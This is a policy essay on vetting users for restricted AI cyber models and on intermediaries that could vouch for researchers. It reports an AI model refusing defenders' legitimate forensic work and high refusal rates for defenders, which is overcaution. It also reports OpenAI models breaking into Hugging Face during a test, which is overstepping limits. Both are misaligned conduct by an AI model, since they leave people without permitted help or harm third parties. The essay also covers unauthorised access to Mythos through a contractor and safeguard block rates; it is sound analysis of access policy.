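# Intermediary institutions and accountable access to AI security tools

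## How AI developers decide who may use their strongest security models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at finding security flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make those two chatbots, therefore reserve their strongest security models, or the versions with the fewest safeguards, for users they have vetted. These are called restricted cyber models, and a programme that lifts some of the usual refusals for approved users is said to provide trusted access. The first users to get access have mostly been large firms and governments. One proposal for extending access to more users is to involve intermediaries, institutions that stand between the developer and a researcher and help decide whether the researcher gets access, or take responsibility for it. How well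 they could do this depends partly on how developers decide now and on what developers cannot know.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual-use requests

Most of the vocabulary for this topic comes from one case in the spring of 2026. Anthropic searched widely used software for flaws with a model called Claude Mythos Preview and found one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

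The mistake in the code is a vulnerability. A program that connects in the way that crashes the machine is an exploit, and one written only to show that the flaw is real is a proof-of-concept exploit. Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers and described it publicly after they had patched it. This is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or a deadline. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal the flaw but lets the company prove later what it knew and when.

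Suppose somebody had asked a model, before the patch, to write the program that crashes an OpenBSD machine. A maintainer would want it to confirm the report and then check that the patch worked, while a criminal would want it to take down a company's firewall. This is a dual-use request, and both people may word it identically. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a simpler example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch the code or break into it.

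Developers train their models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. They also run classifiers, separate automated monitors that look for signs of an attack and can block a request. Neither method can reliably distinguish maintainers from criminals, so refusals strict enough to stop criminals also block maintainers. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have caused friction for people working in good faith. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

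### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which assessed the user as well as the prompt. Individuals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group.

In April OpenAI widened the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for customers in the highest tiers. This variant was trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that individuals verified their identity through a company called Persona, which processed a photograph of a government document. Businesses applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's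 *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use objective criteria, including know-your-customer checks, and to automate them over time. Automation makes decisions more uniform, but OpenAI still writes the criteria and runs the checks. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the result as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities.

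The present arrangement dates from August, when OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two access tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the refusals of general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trains specially for security, and covers exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). According to OpenAI figures reported by The Stack, a technology news site, the Red model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting round a login. The general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% without Blue access and 2.0% with it. Blue access therefore made little difference for a researcher who needed a working exploit chain, though these figures don't measure how well it serves the work it is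 meant for, such as sorting bug reports.

Individuals can normally go no higher than Blue because only businesses may apply for Red. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, hold a paid plan, verify their identity and secure the account with a physical security key; existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. Completing these steps does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also weighs the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. It does not offer Daybreak in every region. If an applicant fails verification and the account remains ineligible, OpenAI support staff cannot overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. After a technical fault in the verification process, OpenAI corrected the fault, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, apologised, and invited their holders to apply again.

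Changes since October have mostly left individuals further behind. In November, OpenAI announced a stronger security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, and even Red organisations need separate approval to use it. The newer general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on the earlier Astra model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers complain Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who strip the guardrails from freely downloadable models.

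Approved users still face scrutiny and limits. Daybreak does not include zero data retention (under which the developer keeps no record of prompts and answers) by default. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict permissive models when it knows little about the user, such as when requests arrive through another company's platform. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

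They also may not resell the access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. An intermediary such as a university would appear to break the last rule if it opened its approved account to researchers from elsewhere, unless it was admitted to the separate partner programme to which OpenAI refers outward-facing services.

### Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started by giving access to organisations through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside partners, ten of them large companies, for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised credits worth as much as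 $100 million for using the model, and said it would donate another $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. Anthropic suggested at the time that an independent third-party body, with members from business and government, might be the right body to run such work in the medium term.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) shows that the company chose partners by how many people a major attack on them could affect, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most partners. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*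 (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

Anthropic had by then admitted about 200 organisations. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools, roughly a thousand times as many.

On 6 October Anthropic widened access by merging Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* explained that the older version of that programme had reduced safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models, while Glasswing members had the more capable Mythos line. The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Individuals can apply for the lowest. Existing Glasswing members move into the highest without new approval for the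 models they already use, but Anthropic reviews new applicants for that tier together with the US government. In June the government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's models.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and checking of vulnerabilities | For individuals: identity check, paid plan, physical security key |
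| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval, stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Much the same as Blue | Identity or business check, data retention |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of security work, background checks on staff |
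| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Joint review with the US government |

OpenAI withholds its specialised models from Blue users, while Anthropic lets Defense users have Mythos and varies how much the safeguards block. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack exercises, running each five times. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense Access is not meant for full attacks, so many of those blocks show the safeguards working as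 designed. However, independent researchers whose legitimate work resembles such an attack have no higher tier to apply for.

Anthropic has kept revising the programme. By early December it had added a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and aimed to answer Defense applications within two days, down from the seven business days it had promised in October. Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand. From 15 December, Defense Access requires sign-in methods that resist phishing and bans long-lived API keys, the credentials that let software call the model.

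Anthropic's rules on outside use are looser than OpenAI's general ban. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets an approved organisation apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over only finished results. An intermediary that ran the model for researchers and passed on the findings would work in much the same way. Products in which customers type their own prompts cannot yet get approval, which seems to rule out an institution that wants to host outside researchers.

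### What a developer can and cannot see

Once somebody has applied, a developer has their identity documents or business registration, their account's security settings and history, and their description of the work. If it retains data, it can also examine prompts and answers, and it may learn things from a series of requests that it would not learn from any single one.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also relies on the judgement of other bodies. A testing firm can qualify with full membership of FIRST (the international forum of incident response teams), an accreditation from a scheme such as CREST, or a recent credit in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). A smaller firm with none of these can offer certified staff, a year-old business registration and a report or reference from a client.

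Permission is much harder to check. Someone might ask a model to get past the login page of a hospital's server. The hospital may have hired them to try this within an agreed scope (the systems and methods the owner has authorised), or may never have heard of them. Any agreement is in a contract or email that the developer does not have. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation comes from the applicant. A researcher can also lie in a prompt or misread the scope.

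Supervision also affects the risk a user poses, but a student who writes exploits under a professor who reads every result could send the same prompts as one who works alone. Neither company lists a reference from a supervisor or colleague among the things an individual should prepare.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is a sensible guard against forgery, but it favours people whose standing is on public record. The trust that someone has earned over years from the maintainers of a small project may leave no trace that a reviewer in California could find.

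Some of a developer's judgements concern the people and institutions around an applicant more than the applicant itself. In October Anthropic said that one of its grounds for refusing an organisation is the risk that others might divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It also said it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

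Four kinds of institution have been proposed as intermediaries. Many universities have committees that review the ethics of a study before it begins. National computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs or CERTs) handle security incidents for a country and often help pass vulnerability reports from finders to software makers. Open-source foundations, such as the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation, provide money, infrastructure and legal support to projects whose code anyone may read and reuse. Bug bounty platforms are companies that connect organisations with outside researchers, who are paid for valid vulnerability reports if they keep to the scope each organisation sets.

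## What an intermediary would do, and the argument for having one

Suppose an independent researcher finds a memory error in a widely used open-source library that unpacks compressed files. She believes an attacker could use it to take over a computer, and the volunteers who maintain the library want proof before they drop other work to fix it. She wants a restricted cyber model to help her write a proof-of-concept exploit and try it on her own machine. As an individual, though, she can apply only for Daybreak Blue or Defense Access, and neither covers exploit development. An institution that knew her could vouch for her, sponsor her, host her work, or run the model on her behalf.

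### Four roles

Vouching requires the least of the institution. A university where she once taught tells the developer that she is who she claims to be, knows how to handle an exploit and has a legitimate purpose. She applies for her own account, and the developer decides whether to approve it. The developer sees what she types, but the university doesn't. If she later attacks somebody with the exploit, she is responsible, and the university loses only some credibility with the developer.

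A university that sponsors her makes the same statement and also accepts consequences if she misuses the access. It might lose the right to sponsor others or have to pay for an investigation. She still uses the model herself, perhaps through an account in the university's name. The university now has a reason to see her prompts too. The developer may insist on approving each person, or let the sponsor admit people within agreed limits.

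Under hosting, the university holds the account and provides a controlled environment, such as a virtual machine with the library installed and no internet access. Statistical agencies do something similar for researchers who work with confidential data. The university decides whether she can use the environment and can monitor what she does there. She is accountable to the university, which is accountable to the developer for everything that happens on its account.

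If the university runs the model on her behalf, she sends in the flaw, and staff write the prompts and pass on only the results. But the result she wants is the exploit, so if staff hand it over, she has the dangerous item without having used the model. Staff could instead keep the code and send her and the maintainers a recording of the test. The recording would be enough to convince the maintainers, but it would be less useful to her if she wanted to adapt the exploit to test the patch.

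| Role | Who holds the account | Who sees the prompts | Who decides on access | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Researcher | Developer | Developer | Researcher |
| Sponsoring | Researcher, perhaps in the sponsor's name | Developer, and sponsor if agreed | Developer, or sponsor within agreed limits | Researcher and sponsor |
| Hosting | Intermediary | Intermediary and developer | Intermediary, under the developer's terms | Intermediary to the developer; researcher to the intermediary |
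| Running on behalf | Intermediary | Intermediary and developer | Intermediary, under the developer's terms | Intermediary for its use of the model; researcher for her use of the results |

The table assumes that the developer retains data, since otherwise it may not see the prompts. Hosting the tool or running it on a researcher's behalf gives the intermediary more control, but both require equipment and skilled staff. Both may also require the researcher to show an unpublished flaw to strangers. A bug bounty hunter, who usually gets paid only for reporting a flaw first, might refuse.

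### Proposals for intermediaries

A detailed proposal for something like sponsoring came out two years before restricted cyber models did. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote about people who look for flaws in AI systems themselves, for instance by trying to make a chatbot write text it should refuse to write. Developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work, and researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who did such research in good faith and followed the rules on disclosure. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts.

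A company that makes the second promise has to distinguish researchers from malicious users. Longpre and colleagues suggested delegating that task to universities, government bodies or civil society organisations. Each partner would have its own API keys and could authorise its own network of researchers. The developer could trace all use to those keys, and the partner would be "responsible for any misuse tied to their API keys". They suggested piloting this with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme through which AI developers already provided credits to researchers. They also cited the University of Michigan's role as the trusted intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data as a precedent.

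Much depends on what "responsible" means, which could be anything from losing access to paying for the damage. The proposal would also need changes before it could cover exploits, because its protections depend partly on judging a researcher's conduct afterwards. If someone gets a chatbot to write something vile and reports it to the company, a review a month later is probably soon enough, but an attack using a working exploit may already have happened by then.

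In 2025, policy researchers applied similar ideas to cybersecurity and suggested that a third party, such as an independent body that accredits cyber experts, could run the access process instead of the developer. Such a body might have more expertise, and it could step in when the developer has a conflict of interest because the applicant is a competitor. The researchers also sketched a scheme in which a model would refuse most users' requests for exploits but answer those of authorised researchers, who might come through bug bounty programmes and universities. These users would verify their identity, reauthenticate whenever they used the advanced functions, and accept closer logging. Developers might not take part unless governments protected them from liability. The sketch did not settle what a bounty programme or university would check, or what responsibility it would bear if it misjudged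 someone.

Some 2026 proposals are less specific. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) recommended "funded access for academic and civil-society researchers" without specifying who should select the researchers. The independent body that Anthropic suggested in April would run security projects rather than vet researchers. None of these proposals has yet become a scheme that a university could join.

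Anthropic has a procedure in which another company acts as an intermediary. People who use Claude through that company's coding tool ask the company for an enrolment link, sign in to Anthropic's portal, and apply there. This connects the two accounts, but the company doesn't vouch for the applicant's competence or purpose.

### Running on behalf: the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program

Some firms already run AI security tools on behalf of customers as a business. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which security firms use Blue or Red access in their work for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists sixteen partners, all of them companies, ranging from consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG to technology firms such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

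Access to the models stays with the partner. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways for customers to benefit. The partner can build a model into a product that performs a limited task and returns selected output, or offer a managed service in which its trained staff operate the model. Under a managed service, a hospital that wanted a penetration test would agree with the partner on which systems to test. The partner's staff would then prompt the model, review what it found and report to the hospital. Depending on the work, safeguards can include identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

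OpenAI reviews the firms that apply and helps them build and validate their services, including the safeguards. It did not say in the August announcement who is liable if a partner's employee misuses the model. Contracts will have to settle some of this. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* advised providers to specify which systems they may test and who can authorise advanced actions, and to keep records of what the model did.

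Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning behind a similar arrangement. In Anthropic's view, the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone can prompt the model directly and try to steer it towards harm, while a person who can receive only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk. This argument is persuasive for patches and alerts, but much less so when the output is itself an exploit.

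The researcher with the compression library would get little from either arrangement. The partners serve organisations that want to protect their own systems, and she would pay professional rates to test software she doesn't own. A university or foundation that ran the model for people like her would have to find the money elsewhere. One possible source is Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in usage credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. It is starting with a small number of larger grants.

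### The argument, and what can be said against it

The argument for intermediaries starts from the claim that excluding good researchers does harm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared firms that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese technology firms that could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms. Among outside researchers, who had only public models, those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

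Restricting the model seems to have helped the firms that had it. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Meanwhile, the outside researchers moved to software that the model had not reached, and they had weaker tools. Better tools might do the most good there. However, Mosk's data cannot show what the researchers would have found with access to the model. The size of the effects is also less certain because Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules.

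Another argument for an intermediary is that developers lack local knowledge, such as how closely a researcher's supervisor watches her. But developers can see her prompts, which a referee cannot. If she starts asking how to get into a particular company's payroll system, those prompts are better evidence than a letter from a professor who hasn't spoken to her in months. Any one intermediary also has only some of the facts that developers lack. A university may know a student well but not know whether a hospital has given her permission to test its systems. These gaps are a good reason for developers to ask institutions about the specific facts they know, but a weaker reason to let any one institution make the whole decision.

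Supporters also expect intermediaries to gain this knowledge at little cost, because they already work with the people concerned. Longpre and colleagues thought partner organisations would probably help with reviews in exchange for wider participation in research. OpenAI makes a similar case for its commercial partners, which know their customers' systems and how their security teams operate. At a university, though, the professor who knows the student isn't the person who signs the agreement. Because the university would have to answer for the professor's judgement, its lawyers may want a written procedure, a record of each decision and perhaps insurance, all of which add to the cost. OpenAI's partners can charge their customers for this, but a university would struggle to charge an unpaid researcher.

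Accountability would justify the expense. An individual who loses an account may try again under a false name. A university can't easily do that, and it would be risking money, its reputation and its other researchers' access, so a developer has more leverage over it than over a stranger. But a severe penalty could make the university too cautious. If it gains little from approving a good researcher and loses a lot from approving a bad one, it may turn away anybody unusual, including the people without credentials whom the scheme was supposed to reach. The penalty has to be large enough that the university checks applicants and small enough that it still approves unusual ones, and the proposals so far give little idea of how large that is.

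Developers also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security tools, so some applicants are competitors, and others may want to study flaws in the developers' products. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that a fully closed model can leave defence dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions". Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped researchers get into its access programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. They based this on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledged that the sample was skewed. Their account is good evidence that researchers distrusted the process but weaker evidence of favouritism.

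Intermediaries have conflicts of interest too. A bounty platform makes money from the work of the researchers it would vouch for, and a university may favour its own staff. If the developer alone picks the intermediaries, it might also choose only friendly ones, which are unlikely to correct its bias. Longpre and colleagues recognised this danger and wanted the American research programme to help form the network so that companies could not leave out their critics.

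### Widening access without intermediaries

Developers could check more people themselves. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside individuals and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024, few enough for a large company to look up in public records. According to Help Net Security, individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may already qualify for Defense Access. For these people, an intermediary would mostly add paperwork. It could do more for a capable person who has no public record or whose work needs an access tier closed to individuals.

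Better procedures could also reduce some of the unfairness. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies unwilling to share decisions about access instead publish their criteria, answer every applicant within a set time, give reasons, and allow appeals, ideally with independent review. This would help applicants who fail OpenAI's identity check a good deal. It could also show where the existing checks go wrong, though it would not help a developer learn what a maintainer knows about an applicant.

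Governments could choose who gets access instead, as the US government already does in part for Anthropic's highest tier. A government can draw on security clearances and criminal law, and a democratic one answers to voters, but only those in its own country. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that no African organisation was in the Mythos programme, and that no policy adopted in Nairobi or Pretoria could change a decision made by an American company under American strategic conditions. Outsiders can't easily check the first claim because Anthropic has not published a full list of members. The second objection would be even stronger if the US government made the selection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and warns that countries can lose it.

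Open models would remove the need for permission, because anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA and other technology companies formed in the summer of 2026, wants defenders to have these models so that security does not depend on a handful of closed systems. Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders’ hands* reports 27 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation.

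The alliance's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models broke in during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking abilities. According to NVIDIA, closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's forensic work because they could not tell defenders from attackers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) identifies the model that refused as Anthropic's Opus. Hugging Face then ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own infrastructure to analyse more than 17,000 actions, and contained the intrusion. An intermediary could have helped only if it had arranged access beforehand, since a company under attack can't wait several days for a reference.

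NVIDIA concedes that people can misuse open models but says closed ones carry the same risk. However, the developer of a closed model can cut off an abusive customer, while nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run these models, so it has a commercial interest in their spread. That interest can't fully explain the alliance, because at least six founding members, including Microsoft and Cisco, were also Glasswing launch partners and already had Mythos.

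Open models have so far been weaker. Mosk cites independent evaluations in which the Chinese models of the time, many of them open, lagged behind Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That lead may not last, since *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* relays a forecast from developers of models like Mythos Preview that equivalents would spread within six to twelve months. If that is right, a university that needs a year to write its rules, train reviewers and sign an agreement would be too late for any model already in use. The effort would be worthwhile only if developers keep restricting their newest models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far.

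## What makes an intermediary accountable

A university can promise to take responsibility for a researcher before anyone has settled what it must do if she misuses a model. Longpre and colleagues, for example, did not specify who would judge misuse or what the partner organisation would lose. Those details determine whether the promise gives the university a reason to check people carefully.

### Four questions

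In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An intermediary's accountability depends on whom it answers to, what it answers for, what evidence it is judged on, and what sanctions it may face.

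Suppose a university sponsors the researcher who found the flaw in the compression library. The university might answer to the developer, with its own records and the developer's logs as evidence, and lose the right to sponsor others if it falls short. The two still have to agree on what the university is responsible for. If it interviewed her, called her referees and still misjudged her, it has done what it promised if it is responsible only for vetting her, but it has failed if it is responsible for her conduct.

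Liability is narrower than accountability, since it is only a legal duty to pay. An intermediary is liable but not accountable if its insurer compensates a hospital and nobody asks why the intermediary approved the attacker. The reverse is true when a developer suspends an intermediary that owes nobody money. Traceability means knowing who did something. A log may show that an attack came from a university's account, but this does not give the university a duty to explain itself. Accountability still depends on traceability, because a forum cannot judge conduct without knowing whose it was.

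An intermediary can be accountable to others besides the developer. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticised earlier theories for concentrating on the misconduct of people subject to gatekeeping and paying little attention to their rights. She was writing about companies such as internet providers and search engines, whose decisions affect free expression. The stakes are different for a researcher who wants a better AI security tool, but an intermediary could neglect the researcher's rights in the same way. A university that answers only to the developer can turn away a good researcher without giving a reason, and the developer might never hear of it. A right of appeal would make the university accountable to the researcher as well.

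### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). The group relied on the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), also citing Bloomberg, added that the group still had access and had used the model ever since, but not for cyberattacks.

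CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had so far found no breach beyond it. Anthropic's statement did not name the vendor. The investigation was still under way at the time of the April reports, so they do not show whether the contractor had to account for its employee or whether anyone was penalized.

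Stricter checks on outside applicants would probably not have prevented this, since the access belonged to someone inside a firm that Anthropic already trusted. An intermediary that hosts a model would create another such environment, with its own staff and administrators, so it would have to answer for its employees as well as its researchers. About two weeks passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but does not prove, that it had not found the problem itself.

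### When a third party will stop wrongdoing

Legal scholars have long studied when to penalise someone for failing to stop another person's misconduct. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines one form of such liability, which the law imposes on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. An accountant is a typical gatekeeper, because a company that wants to publish false accounts needs an accountant's signature, and the accountant can hinder the fraud by refusing to sign. An intermediary that refuses to sponsor someone has similar power, provided that the person cannot get the model elsewhere.

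Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for compelling someone to act as a gatekeeper:

- Practicable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoers themselves from serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
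- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Cyberattacks often meet the condition about penalties. An attacker may live in a country that will not extradite them, use a false name, or have no money to compensate the victims.

A university or bounty platform may have a private incentive to be careful, because vouching for a criminal would damage its reputation, but reputation has failed to keep other reviewers honest. *Intermediaries Revisited* contrasts the theory that certifiers with a name to protect will be almost infallible with repeated allegations of laxity and self-dealing against even the most established ones, such as the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. *Understanding Enron*, which discusses the American energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, offers an explanation. During the 1990s, the expected cost to gatekeepers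 of going along with managers' misbehaviour fell while the expected benefits rose, and companies had to correct their published earnings more often.

Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to satisfy. Someone rejected by a university can apply through a bounty platform, so an attacker needs to fool only the least careful intermediary. The attacker could also download an open model. Intermediaries therefore add the most protection when the restricted model is much more capable than open ones and when they tell each other, or the developer, whom they have rejected. But if they share rejections, one mistaken rejection could keep a researcher from getting access anywhere.

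How much work detection takes depends on the kind of gatekeeper. Zittrain describes three roles that Kraakman distinguished. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer refuses people on simple grounds, and a chaperone monitors and influences clients through a long relationship. A bounty platform that checks identity documents and past bans would mostly be a bouncer. A university that hosts the model would be closer to a chaperone, and could notice when a researcher's prompts drift away from her project, but this takes far more staff time. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people. Close supervision could harm honest students if they stopped asking a professor for help because the professor was also watching them for signs of crime.

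### How large the penalty must be

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A university sponsors researchers, and careful vetting costs it c = $200 a person, perhaps for an interview and calls to referees. Careful vetting lowers the chance that a researcher misuses their access from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a reduction of d = 0.003. If misuse occurs, investigators trace it to the university's researcher with probability t = 0.5. If they do, the university suffers a penalty L, which includes any money it pays and the value of any access or reputation it loses.

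Careful vetting saves the university, on average, d × t × L for each researcher. A university that looks only at its own costs will therefore vet carefully only if

d × t × L > c, or L > c / (d × t).

With these numbers, L must exceed $200 / (0.003 × 0.5), or about $133,000. For every 1,000 researchers, the university spends $200,000 to prevent three cases of misuse. Investigators would have traced only 1.5 of these on average, so the university's losses from those traced cases would have to exceed $200,000 to justify the spending.

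If investigators trace only one case in twenty, the required penalty rises to about $1.3 million, which many possible intermediaries could not pay. For example, a small open-source foundation with $50,000 in reserve and little else to lose cannot lose more than it has, even if its contract threatens a penalty of a million dollars. Even when investigators trace half of all misuse, careful vetting saves the foundation at most $75 a person, so it will not spend $200. Raising the penalty further would not change this. If the developer paid $150 of the cost of each check, however, the required penalty at that tracing rate would fall to about $33,000, which the foundation could afford.

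An intermediary can also make tracing harder. Zittrain recounts two American court cases about defamatory messages on early online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable, partly because it wrongly believed that the company could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because the company did screen messages, though the court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress later overrode the Prodigy decision. A university that answers only for misuse it knew about would have the same reason to avoid reading its researchers' prompts.

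One remedy is to reward gatekeepers for reporting their suspicions. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, assesses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, based on rules against money laundering. Gatekeepers would have to report a client's suspicious conduct to a regulator, and in return would gain some immunity from later legal action. Tuch points out that broad immunity would give a gatekeeper less reason to keep investigating after it reports, while under narrow immunity the report may increase its legal exposure by proving that it had noticed a warning sign.

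Tuch nevertheless supports the proposal, and it would suit restricted models better than share sales. A developer that receives a report can suspend the account within minutes and examine the logs itself, so it matters less if the university then stops investigating. The immunity could cover the researcher's use of the model up to the report, as long as the university had vetted her properly and reported its suspicions promptly.

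Developers would still run their own checks, and two sets of checks can be weaker than they look. *Multiple Gatekeepers* points out that earlier scholarship mostly assumed a single gatekeeper, although several usually work on one business transaction and depend on each other. The university might assume that the developer's classifiers will catch any misuse, while the developer assumes that the university knows its people. The contract can reduce this risk by assigning each check to one of them. It should also stop the developer from using the university's approval as an excuse. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) argues that authorities should give companies credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability or, at a minimum, their work is transparent.

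### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The calculation assumes that reviewers respond to incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant chose and paid. The regulator could decertify a firm for filing false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

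The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

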